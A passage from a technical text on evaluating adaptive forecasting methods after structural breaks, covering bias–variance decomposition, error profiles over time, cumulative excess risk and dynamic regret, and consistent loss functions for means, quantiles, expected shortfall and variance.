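One way to do this is to draw, say, 50 patterns of breaks and 20 series for each, compute the squared bias within each pattern, and average over the patterns. With only 20 series per pattern, absolute biases would contain a lot of sampling error, so it is better to subtract the variance from the MSE here too.

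Published tables don't always make clear what was fixed across replications, but readers can sometimes infer it from the variance. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, the mean takes a small random step at every date. The forecasts from the 250-observation window have an average variance of 0.0010, which is what the noise around the mean produces by itself. If each replication had its own random path, the variance would be about 0.5. The summed squared error is also lower than the average over many paths would be, at 42 rather than about 64. All 1,000 replications therefore seem to share a single path, and BAWS's small lead over SAWS in this setting, 24.4 against 25.9, might not hold on another.

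### Missed breaks and false alarms

Even with identical breaks in every replication, an adaptive method detects them at different times. Suppose that some dates after a jump of 1, the method has detected it in a share p of the replications and forecasts the new mean there, while in the rest it still forecasts the old one. Ignoring sampling noise,

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

squared error = 1 − p.

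The share of the squared error that counts as variance is p, the share of replications that have detected the jump. When p is 90%, the squared error is 0.10 and 0.09 of it is variance, although all of the error comes from replications that have not detected the jump. A low bias and a high variance therefore do not prove that a method reacts quickly but is noisy.

False alarms increase the variance but add almost no bias, because they push forecasts up as often as down. Suppose that in a calm stretch of A1 a method uses 250 observations in 95% of the replications and only the last 10 in the other 5%. Its variance is then at least 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0022, more than twice that of the 250-observation window. The true variance would be higher, because false alarms tend to occur when the last few observations are unusual.

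Li and colleagues' results for different threshold levels β fit this account. As β rises from 0.80 to 0.99 in A1, the summed variance of BAWS's forecasts of the mean falls from 19.5 to 4.1, while the summed squared bias, obtained by subtraction, rises only from 5.4 to 7.9. Requiring stronger evidence before shortening the window thus removes most of the variance and adds squared bias equal to about two and a half extra dates with a full-size error. Late detection also adds to the variance, so the delay may add somewhat more error than the increase in squared bias. To separate the causes properly, the experimenter can save the window length at each date and calculate the error separately for windows that are too long and too short.

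### Error by time since the break

The average effect over all dates can have the opposite sign from the effect after a break. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) simulate the average of two forecasts with autocorrelated errors and correct it by adding half of its latest error to the next forecast. After the first 60 of 120 dates, the autocorrelations of the two forecasts' errors fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. The correction reduces the mean squared forecast error by 27% over the whole series but increases it by 11% after the break. The first half dominates the average partly because the uncorrected squared errors are about twice as large there.

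Their results also show why the order of averaging matters for ratios. In the reverse experiment, where the autocorrelations rise, the ratio of corrected to uncorrected error is 0.644 over the first 12 dates after the break and 0.5543 over the remaining 48. Over all 60 dates it is 0.5538, slightly below both. This can happen because Liu and Vasnev calculate a ratio for each replication and then average the ratios. If they had averaged the squared errors before dividing, the overall ratio would have to lie between the ratios for the two periods.

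Reporting each regime separately is the minimum. In A1, the 250-observation window has an MSE of 0.001 before the break and 0.085 after it, while the full window has 0.0003 and 0.50. A plot of the squared error against the time since the break is more informative still. These are some points on that profile for the mean in A1, with the 34-observation window that minimises the rolling window's total error there:

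| New observations since the break | Window of 34 | Window of 250 | Full window | Restart at the true break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.923 | 0.981 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.641 | 0.907 | 0.005 |
| 125 | 0.007 | 0.251 | 0.790 | 0.002 |
| 250 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.640 | 0.001 |
| 999 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.0003 |

All methods start with nearly the same error, so the first row can't be used to compare their quality. The shorter window is better for about 230 dates, after which the longer one is.

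Unlike a single MSE for A1, the profile also lets readers work out results for other regime lengths without a new simulation. With jumps of 1, the window of 250 has a lower average error than the window of 34 only if regimes last more than about 11,300 dates, or 45 years of daily trading. With jumps of 0.25, about 700 dates are enough.

*Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024) reports the MSE date by date over 2,000 replications. Ignoring a break in the middle of the sample makes estimates 45%, 50% and 55% of the way through much less accurate, but affects only estimates near the break. The error rises before the break as well as after it because each estimate uses data from both sides of its date. A forecaster has only past data, so if a forecasting method's error rose before the break, it would be a sign that future data had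 leaked into the method.

Some researchers reduce the profile to a recovery time. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) defines this as the first date after a known change when performance returns to its pre-change average. This definition works when only the mean jumps, but not when the variance rises. In A3, the MSE of the 250-observation window settles at 0.004 after the first break, up from 0.001 before it. By this definition, the window never recovers in that regime, even though it contains only post-break data after 250 dates.

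*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) describes an alternative by Shaker and Hüllermeier that avoids this problem. They start timing when performance drops below 95% of its level on a series with only the old regime, and stop when it exceeds 95% of its level on a series with only the new one.

Some methods do not recover before the series ends. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) measures how long the share of outcomes inside the forecast intervals stays below 0.89 after a shift in the mean or variance. If the share has not recovered by the end of the segment, the study records the time elapsed as a lower bound. Dropping such cases would understate how long slow methods take to recover. The study calculates the share over the latest 100 observations, so the measure can lag behind the actual recovery. An experimenter with many replications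 can avoid this lag by averaging across replications at each date instead.

That average can look smooth even when no single forecast path is. For example, if a method switches abruptly to the new mean after 5 dates in some replications and after 40 in others, the average error declines gradually. Adding a few individual paths to the plot, or the 10th and 90th percentiles of the error, shows how individual paths differ from the average.

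Comparing profiles for breaks of different sizes is also useful. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) does this for classification methods, averaging error rates over 100 artificial data streams. Larger changes caused larger initial errors, but not always longer recoveries. Some methods took equally long to recover from changes of every size, and one that monitors for changes recovered much faster from the largest change than from changes half or three quarters as large. Forecasting methods should differ in the same way, since a rolling window takes equally long to recover from any jump, while adaptive windows react faster to larger ones.

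Each point in these curves averages the error over 1,000 consecutive time steps. That would be too coarse for A1, where the rolling window recovers within 250 steps. For most forecasting designs, it would be better to report the error at single dates just after the break and average it over wider intervals later.

Comparing methods at only one point after the break is riskier. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) tests a method that is given the break date and restarts its forecast intervals there. After a simulated mean shift of five standard deviations, it has the smallest reliability gap at the 50th forecast, 0.035 compared with 0.052 for the best of five methods that are not given the date. After real monetary policy decisions, measured at the 10th day, it does worse than all five. The two tests differ in both their data and the time since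 the break, so it is unclear which difference reversed the ranking. Full profiles over time for both tests would have helped to show which.

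## Cumulative loss and cumulative excess risk

Besides bias, variance and mean squared error, Li and colleagues report two totals, summed over the forecast dates and averaged over replications. The first needs only the outcomes, while the second needs the true targets:

cumulative loss: CL = Σ_t ℓ(x_t, f_t)

cumulative excess risk: CR = Σ_t [L_t(f_t) − L_t(θ_t)]

Here ℓ is the loss function, x_t the outcome, f_t the forecast and θ_t the target. L_t(f) is the expected loss from issuing the forecast f for date t. CL is the sum of the forecasts' realized losses, while CR sums only the amount by which their expected loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the target.

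### The noise floor

Under squared loss, the loss at one date splits into three terms:

(x_t − f_t)² = (x_t − θ_t)² − 2(x_t − θ_t)(f_t − θ_t) + (f_t − θ_t)².

The first term averages to the variance of the outcome, σ_t². The second averages to zero, because the forecast uses only earlier observations and these are independent of the noise in x_t. The third is the excess risk. Summing over dates gives

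expected CL = Σ_t σ_t² + CR.

The sum of the variances is the noise floor, which even a forecaster who always issues the true mean has to pay. For the mean, CR is the summed squared error of the previous section. (Huang and Wang define the loss as half the squared error, so the CR of 17.9 for BAWS in A1 would be 9.0 on their scale.)

In A1 the variance is 0.25 on all 1,500 forecast dates, so the floor is 375. In A3 it is 75 for the 300 forecast dates before the first break, 600 for the middle regime and 294 for the last, which makes 969. The published results for the mean agree with both figures:

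| Setting | Method | CL | CR | CL − CR | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | BAWS | 392.96 | 17.93 | 375.03 | 375 |
| A1 | SAWS | 389.89 | 14.83 | 375.06 | 375 |
| A1 | Window of 250 | 460.32 | 85.56 | 374.76 | 375 |
| A3 | BAWS | 1,034.75 | 64.19 | 970.56 | 969 |
| A3 | SAWS | 1,265.89 | 297.79 | 968.10 | 969 |
| A3 | Window of 250 | 1,393.01 | 422.88 | 970.13 | 969 |

The small differences are about the size expected by chance, because the noise averaged over 1,000 replications has a random error of roughly 0.4 in A1 and 1.2 in A3.

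Subtracting CR from CL is a second check for the leak described earlier, in which the 250-observation window includes the outcome being forecast. With this leak, the second term would no longer average to zero, and CL minus CR would fall by 2 × 0.25/250 = 0.002 per date, or 3 over the whole of A1.

The middle regime of A3 contains 40% of the forecast dates but contributes 62% of the floor. Cumulative loss therefore gives most weight to the noisiest regime, even though no method can reduce that noise.

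### Why percentage gains in CL look small

In A1, BAWS has a CR 79% lower than that of the 250-observation window and a CL 15% lower. The absolute difference is about 67 in both cases, but the percentage is smaller for CL because CL includes the floor of 375.

The percentage saving in CL also changes with the noise, even when the saving itself hardly changes. Compared with the same window, BAWS saves 379 in A2 and 358 in A3. These savings are 90% and 85% of the window's CR, but 48% and 26% of its CL, mainly because CL includes the floor, which is 375 in A2 and 969 in A3. A reader who saw only the CL percentages might conclude that BAWS performs badly when the variance breaks.

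Differences in CL don't have this problem. All methods forecast the same outcomes, so subtracting one method's CL from another's removes the floor and estimates the difference in their CRs. This also works on real data if there are enough dates to average out the noise.

Real data can't provide the CR of a single method, because the lowest achievable average loss is unknown. For the S&P 500, the average loss of BAWS was 2.264, about 4% below the 2.357 of the 250-day window. BAWS would have removed about a quarter of the window's avoidable loss if the lowest achievable loss were 2.0, and nearly 60% if it were 2.2.

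Some researchers construct a substitute for the true mean. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, do this for a record of processor use on Amazon's servers. They choose four change dates by hand, treat the average of each segment as its true mean, and compute the cumulative squared error against these averages. The result depends on the dates they chose, and it may favour methods that restart at abrupt changes, such as their own, because the substitute mean changes only in jumps.

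### The excess risk of a quantile forecast

For VaR, the same split into floor and excess applies, but the excess is no longer the squared error. Raising a forecast v of the α-quantile slightly adds 1 − α per unit to the check loss if the outcome is below v and saves α per unit if it is above. If F is the distribution function of the outcome, so that F(v) is the probability of an outcome below v, the expected loss changes at the rate

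(1 − α) × F(v) − α × (1 − F(v)) = F(v) − α.

This rate is zero at the true quantile q, where F(q) = α. Adding up the changes on the way from q to v gives the excess risk:

L(v) − L(q) = ∫ (F(u) − α) du, from q to v.

*Colorful Pinball* (2025) derives this identity in the same way, and *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) also relies on it. Both papers are about prediction intervals, whose endpoints are often quantile forecasts.

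The integral is easy to evaluate for normal data. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and α = 0.95, the results are:

| Size of the error | Squared error | Excess risk if too low | Excess risk if too high | Approximation for small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A forecast that is 1 too low has six times the excess risk of one that is 1 too high, though their squared errors are equal. Above the quantile, F(u) − α is at most 0.05, so a forecast that is 1 too high has an excess risk of at most 0.05. Below the quantile, α − F(u) rises towards 0.95 as F(u) falls. For very large errors of equal size, the excess risk of a forecast that is too low therefore approaches 19 times that of one that is too high.

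The asymmetry changes how much each break matters. Suppose a forecaster knew the old target exactly and issues it once more on the first date after a break:

| Break | Excess loss, mean | Error of the VaR forecast | Excess loss, VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, date 1,001 | 1 | 1 too low | 0.24 |
| A2, date 801 | 1 | 1 too high | 0.04 |
| A2, date 1,401 | 4 | 2 too low | 1.07 |
| A3, date 801 | 1 | 0.18 too high | 0.0015 |
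| A3, date 1,401 | 4 | 1.51 too low | 0.40 |

The breaks in A2 and A3 add the same excess risk to forecasts of the mean. For VaR forecasts, the first break in A3 adds almost no excess risk on the date it occurs, because the target hardly moves.

### Small errors and the density at the quantile

Near the true quantile, F(u) − α is approximately the density of the outcome at q multiplied by u − q. The integral then becomes

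excess risk ≈ ½ × density at q × (v − q)²,

which is the approximation in the last column of the table of errors. It treats errors in both directions alike, so it works well for an error of 0.1 and badly for an error of 1.

For normal data, the density at the 95% quantile is 0.103 divided by the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation halves this density, so the same small error in the forecast quantile adds half as much excess risk under quantile loss. Under squared loss, an error of 0.1 in the forecast mean adds 0.01 to the excess risk at any variance.

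This doesn't make noisy regimes cheap, since forecasts are also less accurate there. The sample 95% quantile of n observations has a variance of about 0.0475/(n × density²). Its expected excess risk is then

0.0475 / (2n × density),

or about 0.115/n when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 0.23/n when it is 1. Doubling the standard deviation thus doubles the cost of estimation error for VaR and quadruples it for the mean.

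The noise floor for VaR is the expected check loss at the true 95% quantile, which for normal data is 0.103 times the standard deviation. Over the 1,500 forecast dates, it adds up to 77.4 in A1 and 120.7 in A3, close to the published CL minus CR for BAWS of 77.3 and 120.7. The middle regime of A3 accounts for 51% of the VaR floor, compared with 62% of the floor for the mean, because the VaR floor grows with the standard deviation rather than the variance.

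A forecast can have a low excess risk and still be far from the true quantile. Suppose a loss is below 2 with 95% probability and above 5 otherwise. F is then 0.95 from 2 to 5, so forecasts of 2.1 and 4.9 for the 95% quantile both have an excess risk of zero. To turn a bound on excess risk into a bound on the quantile's error, *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) therefore assumes that the distribution function rises at some minimum rate. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) bounds the distance between a forecast with a given excess risk and the set of true quantiles. In A1 to A3 the density at the quantile is positive in every regime, so a forecast with an excess risk near zero must also be near the target.

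### CR as dynamic regret

Researchers in online learning, who study decisions made one after another as data arrive, call CR *dynamic regret*. It compares the forecaster with the best forecast at each date, whereas the older static regret uses the best single forecast for the whole period. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) traces dynamic regret in this field to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich.

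Static regret is a poor standard when the mean shifts. In A1, the best constant forecast over the 1,500 dates is 1.67, and its CR is 333. The 250-observation window has a CR of about 85, so its static regret is about −248. It easily beats the best constant forecast even though it takes 250 dates to recover from the jump.

No method can keep dynamic regret low if the target moves enough. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) studies how much the target can move while *sublinear* regret is still possible, meaning that the average regret per date shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

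Huang and Wang answer this for SAWS by counting segments, which are stretches of the series in which the target moves so little that sampling error would hide the movement. When the target is the mean, it may vary by at most a constant times 1/√n within a segment of n dates. A segment can contain several tiny breaks, so there may be fewer segments than regimes.

With one observation per date and a single mean to estimate, their bound on CR is, up to constants and logarithms,

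1 + number of segments + sum of the squared jumps between segments.

The number of segments reflects the loss from learning a new level in each segment. The squared jumps are the squared errors on the first date after each shift, when no forecaster could have known the level had changed. They add up to 1 in A1 and to 1² + 2² = 5 in A2 and A3.

The guarantee for the mean rests on several assumptions:

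- observations at different dates are independent;
- the target stays inside a bounded range;
- the noise does not have very heavy tails, and one limit on its size holds at all dates;
- the constant C in the SAWS threshold is large enough for that noise.

Under these conditions, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − a, where a is the other constant in the threshold. The last condition matters most when the variance shifts. A value of C that is large enough when the standard deviation is 0.5 may be too small when it is 1, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound. SAWS's CR of 298 for the mean in A3 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

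For quantiles, Huang and Wang replace the conditions on curvature and gradients with the weaker condition that the expected loss can't change too steeply as the forecast changes. The resulting bound is also weaker. Ignoring logarithms, it grows with √(J × N) for J segments and N dates, so it doubles when the series becomes four times as long. In both cases, they prove that no method can guarantee substantially slower growth over all series with J segments.

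The √N rate is pessimistic for the simulations here. With normal data and no break, the full window's excess risk for VaR is about 0.115/n after n observations. This adds up to only 0.16 from date 501 to date 2,000, and the sum grows with the logarithm of the length of the series. The theorem's rate is more pessimistic because the theorem also covers distributions with little or no density near the quantile, for which the quadratic approximation fails.

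### The number and size of shifts

An older measure of instability adds up all the target's movements, however they are arranged. Huang and Wang show that this misses differences between patterns of movement. For example, three series of 10,000 dates can each have a total movement of about 100, and a bound based on that total is about 460 for all three. If the target alternates between two levels 0.01 apart, the whole series is one segment and SAWS's bound is of order 1. If the target jumps by 1 on each of the first 100 dates and then stays put, there are about 100 segments. In the worst of Huang and Wang's patterns, where the target drifts one way for about 20 dates and then back, there are about 460 segments.

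Such bounds can still separate good methods from poor ones. If the total movement is fixed, the bound for SAWS grows with the cube root of the length of the series. *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences* (2019) proves that a common alternative, gradient descent with restarts, can't guarantee growth slower than about the square root.

Gafni and colleagues keep the noise variance visible in their bound. Their method averages all data since its last restart and restarts when a test signals a change in the mean. For S changes over T dates, its CR is at most of order

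σ² × (S + 1) × log T + S × M²,

where M is the largest difference between any two regime means. They assume independent data and a known limit on the noise, but no minimum size or spacing of the changes. They also prove that every method must pay at least about σ² × (S + 1) × log(T/(S + 1)) in the worst case.

The logarithm arises because the average of n observations from a new regime has an expected squared error of σ²/n, and the sum of 1/n grows like log n. In A1, the benchmark that restarts at the true break date follows this pattern. Doubling the length of the second regime would add only 0.17 to its CR of 3.0.

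A method can keep CR low without detecting every shift. If an average contains *a* old observations when the mean jumps by *d*, and the forecaster never discards them, the squared bias over all later dates adds up to about *a* × *d*². With 100 old observations and a jump of 0.1, this total is about 1, however long the series continues. In A1 the total would be about 1,000, and the full window accumulates half of it by date 2,000.

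Large jumps add a lot of loss per date, but a good method detects them quickly, so jumps of intermediate size are the hardest. In one experiment, Gafni and colleagues found that jumps near the limit of what their test could detect led to a noticeably higher CR than jumps 2.5 times as large.

### Reading a cumulative curve

Plotting the running total of excess risk against the date shows when a method incurred its costs. For the mean in A1, the running totals are:

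| Up to date | Window of 34 | Window of 250 | Full window | Restart at the true break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,001 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,050 | 15.9 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,250 | 17.4 | 84.6 | 200.4 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 22.9 | 85.3 | 500.7 | 3.0 |

The slope of the curve is the current excess risk per date, while its height is the total excess risk so far. At date 2,000 the curve for the window of 250 is almost four times as high as the curve for the window of 34, but over the last 750 dates it rose by only 0.75, while the curve for the shorter window rose by 5.5. Someone choosing between the two windows for the next calm date should compare the slopes.

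A curve that rises steeply after a break and then levels off suggests slow recovery. A steady climb in a calm regime suggests that the method is discarding useful data. Gafni and colleagues saw an extreme case on the server data when they set the assumed noise level to half its estimate. Their method raised so many false alarms that its cumulative error kept growing, whereas setting the level four times too high did little harm.

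A curve from a single series needs more careful interpretation. Gafni and colleagues plot one for a series of 1,200 dates with a noise standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for 240 dates, drops to 0.5 for ten, and then rises to 2.5 for 410. Their method misses both changes. By a rough calculation, the ten-date dip adds about 22 to the cumulative excess risk and the following 410 dates add about 49, because the average still contains the earlier data. The curve therefore rises more in total over the 410 dates, but far less steeply. With another draw of the noise, the method might have detected one of the changes, so only an average over replications shows its typical excess risk.

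On real data, only the CL curve is available. Its slope includes the noise floor, so the curves of all methods steepen together when volatility rises. Plotting the difference between two methods' cumulative losses is better because the noise floor cancels on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides confidence bands for the running average of this difference. The bands remain valid even if the analyst checks them every day and stops whenever the result looks clear. They cover average performance so far, and a forecaster can be ahead on that average while currently doing worse.

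### What the start date, horizon and break frequency do to the total

Every forecast date counts equally in a cumulative total, so the experimenter's choice of dates determines how much weight each situation gets. If the evaluation of A1 started at date 1,251, after the 250-observation window had recovered, the CR would be 0.75 for that window and 5.5 for the window of 34. Starting at date 501 gives 85.3 and 22.9, respectively. Both start dates are valid, but the later one measures precision in a calm regime, while the earlier one mostly measures recovery from one jump.

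The horizon has a similar effect, because some losses stop after a break and others continue until the series ends. Gafni and colleagues compared their method, whose threshold rises over time, with detectors that use a constant threshold. The series had one jump of 0.75 standard deviations at date 50 and lasted between 5,000 and 30,000 dates. The most sensitive constant threshold had the lowest CR at short and moderate horizons because it detected the jump sooner. But its false alarms kept accumulating, and at long horizons its CR was higher than the rising threshold's.

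Dividing the total by the number of dates adjusts for the length of a series, but not for how often breaks occur. For a rolling window of k observations, a jump of d adds about d² × k/3 to the CR for the mean, provided that the regimes last longer than the window. Each calm date adds σ²/k. With a window of 250 and a standard deviation of 0.5, one jump of 1 adds as much to the CR as 84,000 calm dates, or more than 300 years of daily trading. A jump of 0.1 adds as much as 840 calm dates. In A1, recovery accounts for most of the total even with only one break per thousand dates, but if the jumps were 0.1, recovery and calm dates would contribute about equally.

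Up to a point, the total rises roughly in proportion to the frequency of breaks. Over 1,000 dates, Gafni and colleagues found that the CR of their method grew linearly as they increased the number of changes from 2 to 20. They also let the number of changes grow with the length of the series, T. When it grew like T/log T, or about one change every ten dates in a series of 25,000, the CR grew almost in proportion to T. At that rate, lengthening the series no longer reduces the average excess per date, because each regime ends before the forecaster has learned much about it.

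Some theorists reduce the dependence on start and end dates by bounding the regret on every interval within the series. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* describes several such *strongly adaptive* methods. Under such a guarantee, a method cannot make up for a very bad stretch with a long calm one. Huang and Wang leave open whether SAWS has this guarantee.

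## Matching the loss function to what is forecast

Cumulative excess risk is meaningful only if the loss is consistent for the target. Otherwise some other forecast has a lower expected loss than the true target, and a method can score better by issuing that forecast instead.

### Correct forecasts that lose

Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulated asset whose value each day is the square of a normal draw with mean zero. The variance of the draw, σ_t², follows a GARCH process with a long-run level of 1. A statistician knows σ_t² and issues it as the forecast, which is the true mean of that day's value. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. These are their average losses over 100,000 days, where the relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast:

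| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist has the lowest absolute error and the optimist the lowest relative error, although both ignore the data. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and the median of a squared normal draw is only 0.455 σ_t², because most draws are close to zero. The best forecast under relative error is 2.37 σ_t², so neither loss is suitable for comparing forecasts of the mean.

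The reverse mistake is to judge a median or quantile forecast by its squared error against the outcomes. For Gneiting's asset, a forecaster who correctly issued the median would have a higher expected squared error than the statistician, by about 0.30 σ_t⁴. The problem is worse for a high quantile. Just after the jump in setting A1, the true mean is 2 and the true 95% VaR is 2.82. The correct VaR forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.82² = 0.93. A method that has missed the jump and still forecasts 1.82 has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.18² = 0.28. It appears three times as accurate as the correct forecast because its outdated VaR happens to lie near the new mean.

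Li and colleagues avoid this mistake by computing MSE against the true quantile instead of the outcome, but this MSE can still rank imperfect forecasts differently from check loss. In A2, the VaR forecasts of the 500-observation window have a lower MSE than those of SAWS (0.303 versus 0.373) but a higher excess risk under check loss (51.6 versus 31.5).

The SAWS threshold probably explains this reversal. When the level falls by 1 at date 801, the old VaR forecast becomes 1 too high, which adds only about 0.04 per date to the expected check loss. The threshold is about 0.055 even with 600 observations from the new regime, so the method keeps the old data until the next break. Its forecasts stay almost 1 too high for 600 dates, which raises the MSE a lot but the check loss only a little.

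### Expected shortfall needs a partner

*Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, so unlike VaR, it depends on how large the losses beyond VaR are. For normal data, ES is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, so in A1 it is 2.03 before the jump and 3.03 after.

No loss function is consistent for ES alone in the strict sense that the true value is the only best forecast. Gneiting describes a condition, due to Osband, that a target must meet to have such a loss. If two distributions have the same value of the target, every mixture of them must have that value too. ES fails this test:

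- One portfolio loses exactly 1 every day, so its ES is 1.
- Another loses 20 on one day in 400 and nothing otherwise. Its ES is 20 × 0.0025 / 0.05 = 1.
- If a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds, the worst 5% of cases average 1.475.

The variance fails as well. An outcome that is always 1 has zero variance, and so does one that is always 3, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1.

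The solution is to score a pair of forecasts together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that VaR and ES have consistent joint losses, provided that the quantile is unique and the mean finite. The idea is easiest to see from the quantity

m(v) = v + E[max(x − v, 0)] / (1 − α),

where v is the VaR forecast and x the outcome. It equals the mean of x plus the expected check loss of v divided by 1 − α. It is therefore smallest when v is the true VaR, and its value there is the ES. If e is the ES forecast and is positive, one joint loss from Fissler and Ziegel's family is

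[v + max(x − v, 0) / (1 − α)] / e + ln e.

The expected loss is m(v)/e + ln e. For any v, it is smallest when e = m(v), where it equals 1 + ln m(v). That value is smallest when v is the true VaR, so the two true values together minimise the expected loss.

The family contains two functions that the experimenter can choose. Fissler and Ziegel leave open which choice is best in practice, but it can matter a lot. For the S&P 500, Li and colleagues use a joint loss whose ES part contains the function −1/(1 + exp(e)), which is almost constant for their data because they express log-returns as small fractions such as 0.02. By a rough calculation for normal returns with a daily standard deviation of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the VaR forecast alone adds hundreds of times as much to the expected loss as the same error in the ES forecast alone. If the returns were in per cent, the factor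 would typically be in single figures. The published ranking for the S&P 500 therefore probably depends almost entirely on the VaR forecasts. With the logarithmic loss above, changing the units adds the same constant to every method's loss, so the differences between methods stay the same.

*Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) shows that the mean and variance also have a joint loss, and gives more general results for combinations of targets. The variance is the mean of x² minus the square of the mean of x, and each of these means has a consistent loss, so the two losses can be added. Their relative weight again depends on the units, because the loss for the mean of x is in squared units and the loss for the mean of x² is in fourth powers.

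### Squared error and QLIKE for variance forecasts

If the mean is known, the variance is the mean of the squared deviations from it, and any loss that is consistent for a mean will do. Gneiting gives the general form of these losses. For a forecast f and an outcome y it is

φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f),

where φ is a convex function and φ′ its slope. Choosing φ(u) = u² gives squared error. Choosing φ(u) = −ln u gives QLIKE, a standard loss for volatility forecasts. For a true variance σ² and a forecast h, the two losses are

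squared error: (σ² − h)²

QLIKE: σ²/h − ln(σ²/h) − 1.

Both are zero when h = σ². Squared error depends on the difference between the two variances and QLIKE on their ratio. That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that the true variance is 0.25 on half the dates and 4 on the rest:

| | Forecast when truth is 0.25 | Forecast when truth is 4 | Average squared error | Average QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
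| Method P | 0.5 | 4 | 0.031 | 0.097 |
| Method Q | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

P forecasts twice the true variance in the calm regime, while Q's forecast is 20% too low in the volatile one. P's squared error is a tenth of Q's because squared error depends on the absolute size of the mistake, which is smaller for P. QLIKE depends on the relative size, so Q's QLIKE is about a seventh of P's.

The same difference affects how much each regime contributes to the total loss. With normal data and a known mean, a variance estimated from n observations has an expected squared error of 2σ⁴/n, but its expected QLIKE is about 1/n whatever the true variance. In A3, ignoring the recovery after each break, the middle regime would account for 79% of the squared error of a 250-observation variance forecast but only 40% of its QLIKE, which is the regime's share of the forecast dates.

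QLIKE also depends on the direction of a variance break. The next table follows a 250-observation window after the variance rises from 0.25 to 1, and after it falls from 1 to 0.25, ignoring sampling noise:

| New observations | Squared error, either direction | QLIKE after the rise | QLIKE after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 125 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
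| 200 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first date, the QLIKE loss from missing the rise is 2.5 times the loss from missing the fall. Over the whole recovery, however, the loss totals about 78 in both cases, because it lasts longer after a fall. A method that adapts within 50 dates would avoid most of the loss after a fall, but it would already have incurred over half of the loss after a rise.

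QLIKE needs care with very short windows because it grows without limit as the variance forecast approaches zero. For normal data with a known mean, its expected value is infinite if the forecast uses only one or two observations. A benchmark that restarts at the true break date should therefore keep the old variance forecast until it has at least three new observations, and preferably more, since the expected QLIKE is still 0.45 with five.

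### Noisy stand-ins for the true variance

Analysts can't observe σ² in real data, so they substitute a *proxy* they can compute, such as the squared daily return. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derives the conditions under which a proxy leaves the ranking of forecasts unchanged. The proxy must equal σ² on average, given what the forecaster knew, and the loss must have a suitable form, as squared error and QLIKE do.

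This follows from the general formula above. When two forecasts face the same outcome y, the term φ(y) cancels, so the difference between their losses is linear in y. Replacing y with a noisier measure that has the same mean therefore leaves the expected difference unchanged. Other losses lack this property. For example, if an analyst uses squared error to compare the forecast standard deviation √h with the absolute return, the best forecast is the mean absolute return, which is 0.80σ for normal data, so variance forecasts that are 36% too low would rank best.

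With normal data and a mean of zero, replacing the true variance by squared outcomes has the following effect on methods P and Q:

| | Squared error, true variance | Squared error, squared outcomes | QLIKE, true variance | QLIKE, squared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.03 | 16.09 | 0.097 | 1.367 |
| Method Q | 0.32 | 16.38 | 0.013 | 1.284 |

The differences between P and Q are the same as before but are now small compared with the noise. The average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 2,000 dates under squared error and about 180 under QLIKE. Most of the noise in the squared error comes from the volatile regime, where a squared outcome has a standard deviation of 5.7.

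This noise is unnecessary in a simulation. The experimenter sets σ_t² or, in a GARCH setting, can calculate it from the simulated past, and can use it directly in either loss. Also scoring the same forecasts against squared outcomes would show how well a test on real data could have separated the methods.

Two losses that are robust to a noisy proxy need not rank forecasts similarly. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020) show this in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* and question the habit of using only proxy-robust losses. P and Q are an example of this even when the true variance is known.

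### Why consistent losses can disagree

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out when the choice among consistent losses is harmless. If one forecast has a lower expected squared error than another, it also has a lower expected loss under every other loss that is consistent for the mean, provided that three conditions hold:

- one forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and possibly more;
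- neither forecast contains estimation error;
- both models are correct, given what each forecaster knows.

If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. Patton proves similar results for quantiles and whole distributions.

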